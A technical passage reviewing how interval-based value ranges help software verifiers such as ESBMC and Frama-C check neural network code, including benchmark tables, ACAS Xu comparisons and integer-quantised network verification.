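Eva has another option for formulas in which a variable occurs more than once. It can subdivide the variable's range, evaluate the formula on each piece and join the results. For example, the activation function SoftSign is x/(x + 1) for non-negative x. On [0, 10], plain intervals give [0, 10]/[1, 11] = [0, 10], although the true maximum is 10/11. Ten pieces of length 1 give [0, 1], since the upper bound on each piece [k, k + 1] is (k + 1)/(k + 1) = 1.

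Eva can also keep the branches of the last n if-statements separate instead of joining them immediately. In theory, the analysis time doubles each time n increases by one. For ReLU code, this is the same exponential growth that makes the solver slow.

### ESBMC with and without interval arithmetic

ESBMC's own ranges were much coarser. In 2021 they covered only integer variables, according to Sena and colleagues. The version for SV-COMP 2024, the annual competition for software verifiers, used intervals for booleans and integers. Its developers also switched off interval arithmetic because the analysis was too slow on loops with thousands of statements, so the result of any arithmetic operation got the range (−∞, +∞).

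This would make the analysis nearly useless on a network, even one that used only integers. In the running example, a and b would both be unbounded, and both ReLUs would stay undecided. The branches would still show that ra and rb are not negative, but the analysis would lose even that information at the next addition.

For the competition's programs, however, the choice had almost no drawback. In a 2024 case study, Menezes and colleagues ran ESBMC on 9,537 of them, with limits of 120 seconds and 6 GB of memory per program. ESBMC computed no ranges in one setting, while in the other it used plain integer intervals to simplify the program and added them as `assume` instructions around loops. The figures in the last four rows are averages over programs on which both settings reached the same verdict.

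| | Without intervals | With intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Safe programs proved safe | 2,611 | 2,789 |
| Violations correctly found | 1,657 | 1,654 |
| Unsafe programs reported safe | 7 | 7 |
| Timeouts | 5,112 | 4,848 |
| Out of memory | 119 | 208 |
| Competition score | 6,655 | 7,008 |
| Total CPU time | 10.9 s | 11.1 s |
| Memory | 116 MiB | 132 MiB |
| Preprocessing time | 0.04 s | 0.5 s |
| Solver time | 6.15 s | 5.94 s |

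With interval analysis, ESBMC solved 202 programs that it could not solve without it (the paper's abstract gives 203), but failed on 27 that it had solved before, for a net gain of 175. Almost all of the gain was in proofs of safety. On the programs that ESBMC solved both with and without interval analysis, preparing the intervals took more time than they saved in the solver, so the benefit came from the additional programs solved.

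Many of these programs simulate event systems, in which flag variables record what has happened, and ranges for the flags rule out many paths. Others contain endless loops, which ESBMC handles by k-induction, giving arbitrary values to the variables that a loop changes and checking whether the property still holds. Many of those values never occur, and the ranges exclude some of them. The ranges made results worse for programs generated from hardware descriptions, because computing intervals for thousands of variables in endless loops used up the time or memory.

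A follow-up experiment on the categories in which intervals had made a difference varied where ESBMC used the ranges. "Local" settings add assumptions only about the variables in the statement concerned, while "full" settings add them about every variable in the program.

| Use of the ranges | Safe programs proved | Violations found | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,832 | 997 | 4,565 |
| Simplify the program only | 1,934 | 983 | 4,755 |
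| Assumptions at every statement, full | 1,925 | 926 | 4,680 |
| Assumptions at every statement, local | 1,932 | 990 | 4,758 |
| Assumptions at conditions and assertions, full | 1,928 | 988 | 4,748 |
| Assumptions at conditions and assertions, local | 1,931 | 986 | 4,752 |
| Assumptions at loops | 1,989 | 987 | 4,869 |

The best setting added assumptions only around loops, where k-induction needs them. Adding more did not improve results, because each assumption restricts the search but also enlarges the formula.

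With plain integer intervals, the score was almost the same without interval arithmetic (4,874) as with arithmetic and widening (4,876). With arithmetic but no widening, it fell to 3,989 because the analysis often ran out of time before the ranges stopped changing. The more precise ranges changed solving time by less than 1%.

Applying this result to neural networks would be a mistake. A flag gets its range from constants and conditions, so an analysis can bound it without handling arithmetic, but nearly every value after a network's input layer comes from arithmetic. Part of the gain also came from better k-induction, which doesn't help with feedforward networks because they have no endless loops.

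The study's most dramatic result comes from one industrial program, Intel's firmware for managing processor power. The firmware has about 190,000 lines of C, around 300 global variables that flag hardware events, and an endless loop that simulates those events. ESBMC reached a verdict in eight hours with intervals, but had none after three days without them.

When a program writes through a pointer, ESBMC's analysis resets all ranges to their full extent, which is sound but discards the bounds found so far. This limitation is likely to affect networks in particular, because C code generated for them commonly returns a layer's outputs through an array parameter, which C treats as a pointer.

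### Software verifiers on network code

Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) built *NeuroCodeBench*, a set of C programs with known answers, to measure how well software verifiers handle neural networks. It contains 32 networks and 607 properties, including 100 properties of mathematical and activation functions on their own. To avoid relying on a single tool's verdict, they derived some answers mathematically, found others by running the network on every possible 32-bit input in an interval, and took the rest from the results of the competition for network verifiers. All six tools in their first trial gave many wrong verdicts.

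In 2025, Manino and colleagues expanded the benchmark to the 912 programs mentioned in the first section, of which 450 are safe. The additions include single layers and ReLU networks that encode logical formulas. Eight tools, in their versions for SV-COMP 2024, had 15 minutes of CPU time per program:

| Tool | Correct: safe | Correct: unsafe | Wrong: reported safe | Wrong: reported unsafe | No verdict |
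|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |

CBMC solved the most programs, but about a quarter of its verdicts were wrong. ESBMC solved the most among the tools that made no mistakes. Its 2024 version had interval arithmetic switched off, so its results show what the solver could do with almost no help from ranges on the neurons' sums. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether ranges help on network code.

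Size was the main obstacle. On average, the tools correctly solved 42% of the problems about single layers, but fewer than 10% in every category of complete networks. Only CBMC solved any problems in the largest category, reinforcement-learning controllers with 128 to 512 neurons.

Many of the wrong verdicts have a simpler cause, which is that the tools lack models of functions such as `tanhf` and `expf`. These functions belong to C's mathematical library, `math.h`, so a program that calls them does not contain their code. Without a model, 2LS and CPAchecker often gave up. CBMC treated most of these functions as returning an arbitrary floating-point number, but restricted a few, such as the cosine, to a sensible range.

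Treating an activation function's return value as arbitrary discards the bounds that make the function useful for range analysis. If a network's output is 3·tanh(u) − 2·tanh(v), it lies between −5 and 5 whatever u and v are. Without a model of tanh, the output can be any number, and the solver can report a violation of almost any property by using a value that tanh never takes. This causes false alarms but not false proofs, because the arbitrary values include the correct one. Eva's fallback is riskier. If a library function has no contract (a formal description of its behaviour), Eva derives assumptions from the function's type, and Bühler and colleagues warn that these may not cover the real behaviour.

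Manino and colleagues supplied the missing code by adding the C source of the mathematical functions from MUSL, an open-source version of the C library, and ran the benchmark again. CBMC's wrong verdicts dropped from 121 to 25, and its correct ones from 371 to 354. Pinaka's wrong verdicts dropped from 82 to 5. But the extra code is hard to analyse, and several tools did worse. ESBMC, which already had its own models based on MUSL, went from 162 correct verdicts to 147 and gave three wrong ones. PeSCo's wrong verdicts rose from 10 to 45, and three other tools returned no verdicts.

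CBMC also reported false violations for ReLU networks that never call these functions, so a missing library does not explain all the false results. When Manino and colleagues ran the supposed counterexamples, the outputs satisfied the property.

They also ran the competition versions of ESBMC from 2018 to 2026 on the expanded benchmark:

| SV-COMP edition | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
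| 2018 | 110 | 83 |
| 2019 | 170 | 123 |
| 2020 | 166 | 123 |
| 2021 | 211 | 115 |
| 2022 | 421 | 315 |
| 2023 | 436 | 295 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 |
| 2025 | 231 | 10 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 |

The high counts of 2022 and 2023 came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, which the first version of the benchmark exposed. SV-COMP adopted the expanded benchmark for its 2026 edition. Some verifiers improved afterwards, but less than they had after the first version joined the competition in 2024. ESBMC's 2026 version made no mistakes but timed out on the other 798 programs.

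## How value ranges shrink the solver's search

Value ranges save time only if they change the formula the solver receives. A tool can use them in four ways: add a range to the program as an `assume` statement, delete a branch that no execution takes, replace a variable with a constant when it has only one possible value, or delete an assertion that the ranges already prove. The last three make the formula smaller, but an `assume` makes it larger, so its benefit is less obvious.

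### Ranges in the program

With both inputs in [0, 1], the running example could look like this once a tool has used its ranges:

```c
float a = 2*x1 - 3*x2;
assume(a >= -3 && a <= 2);
float b = x1 + 4*x2;
assume(b >= 0 && b <= 5);
float ra = a < 0 ? 0 : a;
assume(ra >= 0 && ra <= 2);
float rb = b;
float f = ra + rb;
assert(f <= 6);
```

Each `assume` directly follows the statement that computes its variable. The second ReLU was `b < 0 ? 0 : b`, but `b` is never negative, so the expression simplifies to `b`. In the formula, this takes one rewriting rule, which replaces an if-then-else whose condition is false with its "else" part.

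On the smaller square where both inputs lie in [0.4, 0.6], ra has a single value. There a lies in [−1, 0], so ra is always 0 and the tool can replace it with 0. Nothing else uses a, so the tool can also remove its weighted sum, which reduces the network to f = x1 + 4x2. In a larger network, a neuron that always outputs 0 makes its incoming and outgoing weights irrelevant, which removes up to 100 multiplications if each layer has 50 neurons. If a neuron is always active, the tool can remove only its branch, because later layers still need its weighted sum.

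Menezes and colleagues describe this replacement as a form of constant propagation that becomes stronger as the ranges become more precise. They report that single-value ranges are so common in ordinary software that ESBMC v7.4 has special optimisations for them. Such ranges are probably rarer in neural network code, where nearly every value depends on inputs that vary.

Sometimes the ranges alone prove the property. If both inputs lie in [0.1, 0.9], for example, the computed upper bound for f is 6, so a tool can delete `assert(f <= 6)`, leaving nothing for the solver to check. Robustness assertions are harder to delete because they compare two outputs. Each output's range is computed separately, so the ranges prove that one output always exceeds the other only if they do not overlap.

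Not every tool makes all four changes. ESBMC receives ranges from Frama-C only as `assume` statements, and the branch for b < 0 is still in the code. The 2024 version of ESBMC's own analysis can make all four changes. It also uses existing `assume` statements, so when it reaches `assume(b >= 0 && b <= 5)`, it narrows b to that interval. For integer variables, Frama-C's ranges should therefore allow ESBMC to delete branches even with its own interval arithmetic switched off.

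### Fewer combinations of branches

In the running example, the ranges decide one of the two ReLUs, which leaves two combinations of branches instead of four. In general, if the ranges leave u of a network's n ReLUs undecided, at most 2^u of the 2^n combinations remain. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 ReLUs, ranges that decided 250 of them would reduce the maximum number of combinations from about 10^90 to about 10^15.

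The number u depends on the input region as well as the network. On the square [0.4, 0.6] it is 0, so the solver handles only linear constraints.

However, 2^u is a worst case, and deciding a ReLU in advance can save much less than half the work. If a solver tries b < 0 in the example, it finds a contradiction with x1 ≥ 0 and x2 ≥ 0 almost immediately, and modern solvers record the reason for a contradiction so that they don't repeat the attempt. Deciding ReLUs in later layers saves more, because refuting a branch there can involve many earlier neurons, but plain intervals are loosest in those layers and decide the fewest ReLUs there.

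Some indirect evidence that undecided ReLUs matter comes from Relusplitter, a method by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen for making verification problems harder. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, Relusplitter turns decided ReLUs into undecided ones without changing the function that the network computes. The 2026 competition for network verifiers used problems produced this way and gave them three times the usual time limit. In the running example, one could get the same effect by replacing b with

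ReLU(b − 2) − ReLU(2 − b) + 2,

which equals b for every value of b. Both new ReLUs are undecided when b ranges over [0, 5], so u rises from 1 to 3.

### Why a redundant constraint can help

Let F be the formula for the program and the negated property, and let R be the constraints that put each variable in its range. If the ranges are sound, every solution of F also satisfies R. F and F ∧ R therefore have the same solutions, so adding R cannot change the verdict.

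So F already implies R, but a solver has to derive what its formula implies, and this can take a lot of work. Adding the ranges gives the solver some useful consequences that it doesn't have to derive.

Ranges help partly by constraining high-order bits. Solvers usually turn bit-vector arithmetic into a circuit of logic gates, with one true-or-false variable for each bit of each number. Suppose a and b are 8-bit integers. The range [0, 5] for b sets its top five bits to 0, which leaves three bits to search. The range [−3, 2] for a forces its top six bits to be equal, because in the usual encoding small negative integers begin with a run of ones and small positive ones with a run of zeros. Without these constraints, the solver has to work out the high bits from the inputs, through all the additions and multiplications in between.

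Ranges can also expose a contradiction earlier. To prove f ≤ 6 on the unit square, the solver has to show that f > 6 is impossible. With the `assume` statements above, it can reason as follows:

1. Since rb is at most 5 and ra + rb is greater than 6, ra must be greater than 1. The first ReLU must therefore be active, with a > 1.
2. Since ra is at most 2, rb must be greater than 4, so b > 4.
3. With x1 ≤ 1, the condition 2x1 − 3x2 > 1 requires x2 < 1/3. But x1 + 4x2 > 4 requires x2 > 3/4.

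This proves the property without splitting the undecided ReLU into two cases, even though the output range [0, 7] was too wide to prove it. With only two neurons, this saves little work because both cases are easy. But in a deep network, a range in a middle layer can let the solver rule out a combination of values without tracing it all the way back to the inputs.

### Falsifiable properties and the cost of constraints

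Ranges should help less when a counterexample exists. To prove a property, a solver has to rule out every combination of values, so a constraint that excludes many of them at once can shorten the proof considerably. To falsify a property, the solver only has to find one counterexample. Sound ranges exclude no counterexamples and can keep the solver out of regions that contain none, but they don't locate one. If the property were f ≤ 4, for example, a solver that tried x1 = x2 = 1 early would find a violation with or without ranges.

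Proving a property safe tends to be harder than finding a counterexample even without value ranges, so there is more time to save on safe properties. Manino and colleagues tested a version of ESBMC that had almost no useful ranges for network code. It solved 16 of 108 problems about networks whose output can change only slowly with the input. Ten of the solved problems concerned the smallest networks, with layers of four neurons, and the six about wider networks were all falsifiable. ESBMC also solved 16 of 96 problems about networks that encode logical formulas, and the safe ones took considerably longer than the falsifiable ones.

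Extra constraints also add work, because every comparison adds gates to the solver's circuit that the solver has to track as it assigns values. The amount of work depends on how often a tool repeats each range. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 600 intermediate variables if each pre-activation and each neuron output has its own. Stating each range once takes 600 `assume` statements, while restating every range after each of the 600 assignments takes up to 360,000.

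In Menezes and colleagues' case study of ordinary C programs, ESBMC found about 6% fewer violations when it repeated assumptions about all variables at every statement than when it used ranges only to simplify the programs. The number of proofs barely changed.

### Letting the solver find the decided branches

A tool can also find decided branches by asking the solver about each one. Sena and colleagues illustrate this with a small program for three neurons, which in shortened form is:

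```c
_Bool x = nondet_bool(), y = nondet_bool();
int a = 2*x - 3*y;  a = a < 0 ? 0 : a;
int b = x + 4*y;    b = b < 0 ? 0 : b;
int f = 3*x + y;    f = f < 0 ? 0 : f;
assert(a <= 2 && b <= 5 && f <= 4);
```

The first two neurons are the same as in the running example, but each input is now either 0 or 1. The third neuron computes its sum from the inputs alone. Before the ReLUs, the three sums have the ranges [−3, 2], [0, 5] and [0, 4].

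As ESBMC works through this program, it can use the solver to check whether each ReLU's condition can be true and whether it can be false. Both are possible for a < 0, so ESBMC keeps the first ReLU. The solver finds that b < 0 and f < 0 are impossible, so ESBMC removes the other two ReLUs. The bounds also prove all three parts of the assertion.

Running an interval pass first gives the same result with much less computation. The program has six weights, and multiplying each by both endpoints of its input takes 12 multiplications. Without this pass, the solver may have to process six queries, two for each ReLU.

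The deeper the network, the more computation an interval pass saves compared with querying the solver about each neuron. Checking whether a neuron's pre-activation can be negative is a verification problem on the part of the network leading up to that neuron, and the solver may have to split undecided ReLUs in earlier layers into cases. A network with 300 ReLUs could require 600 such queries, two per ReLU, before the solver starts on the property. The interval pass still takes only about as much computation as two runs of the network.

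In return, the solver's answers are exact. If the program computed the third sum as a + b, using the values before their ReLUs, interval analysis would ignore how a and b depend on each other and leave the third ReLU undecided, but the solver would still find that the sum is never negative.

To reduce the cost, ESBMC can use incremental solving. Instead of starting afresh with each question, the solver keeps the part of the formula that the questions have in common, along with facts it has already derived. Sena and colleagues expected this to speed up verification, but in their experiments it didn't. They suspect that deriving and storing the facts took more time than the smaller search saved. They suggest that it might pay off when a user checks many properties of one network, or wants to remove unnecessary neurons before putting the network on a small device. (A neuron that is inactive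 throughout the verified region may still matter for inputs outside it.)

### From a trained network to a verdict

QNNVerifier, the tool that came out of this work, computes the ranges before it calls the model checker. Song and colleagues describe its workflow in five steps:

1. The tool converts a trained network to C. It accepts common formats such as ONNX, Keras and TensorFlow.
2. The user adds `assume` statements for the allowed inputs and `assert` statements for the property.
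3. Frama-C computes a range for each neuron, and QNNVerifier inserts the ranges into the code as further `assume` statements.
4. The tool replaces the arithmetic operations that the user has selected with fixed-point versions, and smooth activation functions with lookup tables. The tables supplied for sigmoid and tanh have an error of at most 0.002.
5. ESBMC verifies the resulting program.

The order of steps 3 and 4 could cause a problem. Frama-C analyses the code before the tool changes its arithmetic, so rounding could then push a value slightly outside its range. In Sena and colleagues' example, however, the code already contains the fixed-point operations and tables when Frama-C computes the ranges.

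### How much time ranges saved

Sena and colleagues tested the effect of ranges on two small classifiers. The Iris network identifies three species of iris from four flower measurements. It has one hidden layer of 7 neurons and uses tanh activations. The Vocalic network recognises vowels in 5 × 5 pixel images. It has hidden layers of 10 and 4 neurons, five outputs and sigmoid activations.

Each property required the network to give the same classification for every input in a box around a reference input. There were 52 properties, from nine box sizes for each species and five for each of the five vowels. Sena and colleagues checked each property in 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit fixed-point arithmetic, for a total of 156 problems. They ran ESBMC 6.6.0 with the solver Yices, without a time limit, on a machine with 128 GB of memory. With the standard settings, 94 problems were safe and 62 were falsifiable.

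Frama-C's ranges reduced verification time by up to two orders of magnitude on safe problems. They brought no apparent improvement on falsifiable ones, as one would expect if counterexamples are easy to find. ESBMC's own interval analysis made almost no difference on either kind of problem. Sena and colleagues attribute this to the analysis covering only integer variables, while their code contained many floating-point computations.

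They also varied other parts of the method, which helps to put the effect of ranges in proportion:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add Frama-C's ranges | Up to about 100 times faster on safe problems, no apparent gain on falsifiable ones |
| Add ESBMC's own ranges | Almost none |
| Switch off expression simplification | No problem finished within 128 GB of memory |
| Switch off slicing | Slightly slower, mostly on problems that were already quick |
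| Switch off constant propagation | None |
| Switch on incremental solving | No improvement |
| Use Yices instead of Boolector, another solver | Faster on most problems, in some cases by two orders of magnitude |

The method did not work without expression simplification, which applies rules such as replacing an if-then-else term with its else branch when the condition is false. The choice of solver mattered about as much as the ranges did. Most runs with Z3, one of the best-known SMT solvers, did not finish.

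Slicing removes statements that cannot affect the assertion. In the three-neuron program, if the assertion were only f ≤ 4, slicing would remove a and b. But in most networks nearly every neuron contributes to the output, so slicing can remove little. Constant propagation had no effect because every input could vary, which left no constants to propagate.

The speed-up from Frama-C's ranges is impressive, but the experiment is narrow. The factor of 100 is the best case, and the results are plotted for individual problems, with no average given. Of the 94 safe problems, 72 use the Iris network, which has just 10 neurons including its outputs. The problems also overlap, because a proof for one box also holds for every smaller box around the same reference input when the arithmetic is the same.

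Neither network contains a ReLU, so the speed-up cannot come from reducing 2^n combinations of ReLU branches to 2^u. Sena and colleagues replaced tanh and sigmoid with lookup tables, and the ranges probably fixed high-order bits and limited which table entries the solver had to consider. The experiment supports adding sound ranges as constraints, but it does not test how much faster a solver runs when ranges determine which branch a ReLU takes.

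The reported times also exclude Frama-C's running time, because they measure only ESBMC on code that Frama-C had already annotated. Verification times spanned six orders of magnitude across the study's experiments with different word lengths. Running Frama-C could easily take longer than the time it saves on the quickest problems, but for networks this small, its running time should hardly matter on the slow ones.

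### The comparison on ACAS Xu

Sena and colleagues then compared their complete method with two verifiers for real-valued ReLU networks. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex and splits a problem into smaller ones as needed. Neurify computes bounds for each neuron as linear expressions in the inputs, and splits ReLUs when the bounds are too loose. The test was property 1 of the ACAS Xu benchmark, which applies to 45 networks:

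| Tool | Networks verified | Timeouts | Speed compared with the method of Sena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC with Frama-C's ranges | 45 | 0 | |
| Marabou | 32 | 13 | Considerably slower |
| Neurify on up to 22 processors | 45 | 0 | Faster on most networks |
| Neurify on a single thread | 45 | 0 | Slower on 24 of the 45 networks |

This was a good result for a general-purpose software verifier. These networks have 300 hidden neurons in total (Song and colleagues mistakenly give 300 per layer), far more than the Iris and Vocalic networks have. But it is hard to tell how much the ranges helped, because there was no run without them. Sena and colleagues attribute the advantage over Marabou to ESBMC's more efficient formulas.

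The choice of property also limits the comparison. Property 1 was chosen because the other tools had the fewest timeouts on it. It holds for all 45 networks, so the test does not measure how ranges affect the search for counterexamples. Property 1 is also the kind of problem on which ranges had helped in the earlier experiment.

The biggest difficulty is that the tools verified different functions. Marabou and Neurify worked on the real-valued networks, while ESBMC checked 32-bit fixed-point versions. These used 28 bits for the sign and whole part and 4 for the fraction, so neighbouring values were 1/16 apart and a weight of 0.03 would become 0. If many weights become 0, the network is simpler and perhaps easier to verify. This might partly explain why ESBMC's times were almost constant across the 45 networks, though Sena and colleagues also attribute that to its optimised formulas.

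### Developments since 2021

These comparisons are five years old and do not show how the tools would rank today. The 2026 competition used all ten ACAS Xu properties, with 186 problems in total and a limit of 116 seconds for each. Ladner and colleagues recall that when researchers first verified these properties, some problems took days and others never finished.

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) compares the new version of Marabou with an older one on a range of benchmarks. On 17 problems from one benchmark family, both versions ran for an hour without reaching an answer, but the new one used between 13 and 27 times less memory.

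Computing ranges first and then calling an exact solver is still competitive for small networks. One of the methods in α,β-CROWN, the winner in 2026, computes tight bounds for the neurons, then passes the problem to a solver for mixed-integer programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided ReLU needs a variable that is 0 or 1, depending on the branch, but decided ReLUs don't.

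The evidence on software verifiers has improved less. Menezes and colleagues compared runs with and without ranges, but they did not use neural network code. Manino and colleagues did test network code, but they did not measure the effect of adding ranges. Of these studies, only the 2021 experiment on the Iris and Vocalic networks isolates the effect of ranges on a software verifier checking a neural network.

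## Value ranges in integer-quantised networks

Networks that compute only with small integers provide better evidence than the Iris and Vocalic experiment on how much a solver gains when ranges decide branches in advance. These networks need less memory and energy than floating-point networks, and industry uses them widely. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) cite Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, designed mainly for 8-bit networks.

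### One neuron in integers

In the networks that Henzinger and colleagues verify, a neuron has integer inputs x1, …, xn, integer weights and an integer bias b. It computes its output y in three steps:

1. Weighted sum: s = w1x1 + … + wnxn + b.
2. Shift: t = ⌊s / 2^d⌋, which drops the last d bits and so rounds down.
3. Clipping: y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, t)).

A product of two fixed-point numbers has more fractional bits than either factor, so the shift restores the original format, which the next layer requires. The third step is a ReLU with an upper limit, so that the output fits into N bits.

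The analysis applies these steps to an interval in the same way as to a single integer. The rule from the second section gives the smallest and largest sums, and actual inputs produce both because the endpoints are integers. Shifting and clipping never reverse the order of two numbers, so the analysis only needs to apply them to the endpoints. It performs the same integer operations as the network, so it doesn't need a safety margin for rounding.

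In the integer-quantised version of the running example, both inputs are integers from 0 to 15 in units of 1/16, so 15 represents 0.9375. With d = 2, the neurons' outputs are in units of 1/4, and with N = 4, they lie between 0 and 15.

| Step | First neuron, 2x1 − 3x2 | Second neuron, x1 + 4x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | [−45, 30] | [0, 75] |
| Shift by 2 bits | [−12, 7] | [0, 18] |
| Clip to [0, 15] | [0, 7] | [0, 15] |

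The lower bound −45 becomes −12 because −11.25 rounds down. The ranges can still contain integers that never occur. For example, 2x1 − 3x2 is never −44.

If the output adds the two neurons without another clip, its range is [0, 22] in quarters, so it is at most 5.5. This proves f ≤ 6, which plain intervals could not do for the real-valued network. If the neurons were not clipped either, the upper bound would be 7 + 18 = 25 quarters, or 6.25, and the proof would fail. But the clip also changes the function. It limits the second neuron to 3.75, which is also the integer network's largest output, while the original network reaches almost 4.7 on the same inputs. The proof therefore does not apply to the original network.

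Clipping helps more in deep networks. In an ordinary ReLU network, the ranges can widen by a large factor at every layer, but in an integer-quantised network, clipping keeps each layer's outputs within [0, 2^N − 1]. In the worst case, an analysis starts the next layer with this full range for every input, so errors from earlier layers cannot widen it further. Henzinger and colleagues chose plain intervals partly for this reason. They also point out that the extra bend that clipping adds to the activation function makes linear bounds less effective.

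### How hard the problem is in theory

Verification is NP-complete for real-valued ReLU networks. Henzinger and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard for integer-quantised networks, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

The proof starts from logical statements such as "for every p there is a q with p ≠ q", where the variables are true or false. This statement is true if some table lists a suitable q for each p. With k "for every" variables, such a table can have 2^k entries, which is too many to write down. However, a single neuron with 2^k bits can hold the table, and the description of the network stays short because writing the *number* 2^k in binary takes only k + 1 digits.

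In the example, k is 1 and each neuron has two bits, one for each value of p. The network produces the constant 01 for p, and the input supplies the table for q. If the input is 10, the two vectors differ in every position, so the statement is true. If the order is reversed to "there is a q such that for every p, p ≠ q", q must not depend on p, so the network copies one bit of the input to both positions, and q can only be 00 or 11. Each matches 01 in one position, so the statement is false. The output condition evaluates the formula in all 2^k positions at once with bitwise operations. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) build the constants and copies from shifts and additions, with at most 2k + 4 neurons for each variable.

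The theorem applies only to output conditions with bitwise logic on whole bit-vectors, whereas most properties in practice, including robustness, are combinations of linear inequalities. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their logic can express these properties but is strictly more powerful than necessary. For these properties, they give only an argument that the problem is NP-hard.

The proof also needs neurons of enormous width. With 8-bit neurons, one can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network, so the problem is in NP. Henzinger and colleagues suggest that their theorem helps explain why tools for quantised networks lagged behind those for real-valued ones, but I doubt it explains much of the gap for 8-bit networks. I find their other explanation more convincing, which is that rounding turns the activation function into a staircase with up to 2^N steps,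 and methods based on linear programming work well only when a function has few linear pieces.

*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) relies on a polynomial bound on the size of solutions to linear programs.

### Three ways to shrink the formula

Henzinger and colleagues started from an existing translation of integer networks into bit-vector formulas and made three changes. The first two use value ranges.

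**Fewer comparisons.** A clipped ReLU contains two comparisons, one with 0 and one with M = 2^N − 1. Let [l, u] be the range of t, the value after the shift. Depending on the range, the tool can drop one or both comparisons:

| Range of t | Clipped ReLU becomes | Comparisons left | Example for N = 6 (M = 63) |
|---|---|---|---|
| u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | [−40, −3] |
| l ≥ M | M | 0 | [70, 95] |
| l ≥ 0 and u ≤ M | t | 0 | [5, 40] |
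| l < 0 and 0 < u ≤ M | max(0, t) | 1 | [−20, 40] |
| 0 ≤ l < M and u > M | min(M, t) | 1 | [10, 90] |
| l < 0 and u > M | max(0, min(M, t)) | 2 | [−20, 90] |

Both versions of the paper print the third condition as u ≥ 0 and l ≤ M, which must be a misprint. Every range that fails the first two conditions satisfies the printed third one, so the last three rows would never apply. A tool that followed it would remove both clips for a range such as [−20, 90] and verify the wrong network.

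In the running example, the ranges after the shift are [−12, 7] and [0, 18], so each neuron keeps one of its two comparisons.

**Shorter bit-vectors.** A solver needs a fixed width for every variable, and the weighted sums need the widest ones. The product of two k-bit numbers takes up to 2k bits, adding n products takes up to log2(n) more, and one bit holds the sign. Without ranges, a safe width is therefore

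2k + log2(n) + 1.

For 6-bit numbers and the 784 pixels of a small image, this is 22.6, or 23 bits after rounding up. If the analysis has found a range [l, u] for the sum, a width of

1 + log2(max(|l|, |u|) + 1)

is enough. For the range [−500, 900] this is 10.8, so 11 bits suffice. (Eleven bits hold every integer from −1,024 to 1,023.) A partial sum may leave the range along the way, but this does no harm. Bit-vector addition wraps around, so the total is still correct as long as the total itself fits.

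The tool reduces the number of multiplications in the formula by reusing products, which doesn't require value ranges. Rounding often makes weights equal. If all 8-bit values are equally likely, two connections from the same neuron have equal weights with a probability of about 0.4%. Products can also be reused when weights are related. For example, if the formula already contains 3x, shifting it one bit to the left gives 6x. The tool sorts each neuron's outgoing weights by absolute value and looks for a product that it can copy, negate or shift.

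### What each change contributed

The test network has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, and 10 outputs. It has 52,650 parameters and uses 6-bit arithmetic. Henzinger and colleagues trained one copy on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and another on Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing). They then checked whether the classification stays correct when every pixel may change by up to ε.

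Their solver, Boolector, relies on a SAT solver, which handles propositional logic. The table compares the old translation with the new one, using the SAT solver CaDiCaL for both:

| Dataset | ε | Problems | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99 | 92 | 99 |
| MNIST | 2 | 99 | 20 | 94 |
| MNIST | 3 | 96 | 2 | 71 |
| MNIST | 4 | 97 | 1 | 54 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 87 | 44 | 76 |
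| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 90 | 7 | 73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3 | 43 | 1 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 44 | 0 | 18 |

On MNIST, with the same SAT solver, the median time for a solved problem fell from 2,798 seconds to 5, a factor of about 560. This probably understates the improvement, since the new median includes many harder problems that the old method never finished. The paper's headline speed-up of three orders of magnitude comes from comparing the new method with the old translation run on an older SAT solver, Lingeling, which had a median of 8,803 seconds.

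To find out which change mattered, Henzinger and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with one part switched off at a time:

| Setting | Solved, out of 391 | Total time on solved problems |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 318 | 7.9 hours |
| No reuse of multiplications | 316 | 7.7 hours |
| No minimum bit widths | 315 | 5.1 hours |
| No simplification of clipped ReLUs | 88 | 83.2 hours |
| No value ranges | 107 | 126.0 hours |

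Inferring value ranges roughly tripled the number of solved problems, and nearly all of the gain came from removing comparisons. Only one architecture, with 96 hidden neurons, was tested, but the effect is too large to be noise.

Shorter bit-vectors, in contrast, let the tool solve only three more problems. When it used ranges for bit widths but not for the ReLUs, it solved 88 problems, compared with 107 without any ranges. This is surprising because dropping the *last* bit of every variable had halved the solver's time on average in earlier work by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner.

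Henzinger and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in Boolector, which first tries a fast local search for a solution and translates the formula into propositional logic only if that fails. Shorter vectors make the propositional formula simpler, but they also create extra dependencies between variables, which could make the local search less effective. Local search can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, so if this explanation is right, performance should suffer mainly on falsifiable problems. The published results don't separate falsifiable problems from safe ones.

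There is probably also a simpler reason. The last bit of a number carries information, so the solver has to search over its values, and removing it changes the network. The surplus bits at the front are all copies of the sign bit, so once the solver has determined the lower bits, it has little left to decide.

### Choosing the number format

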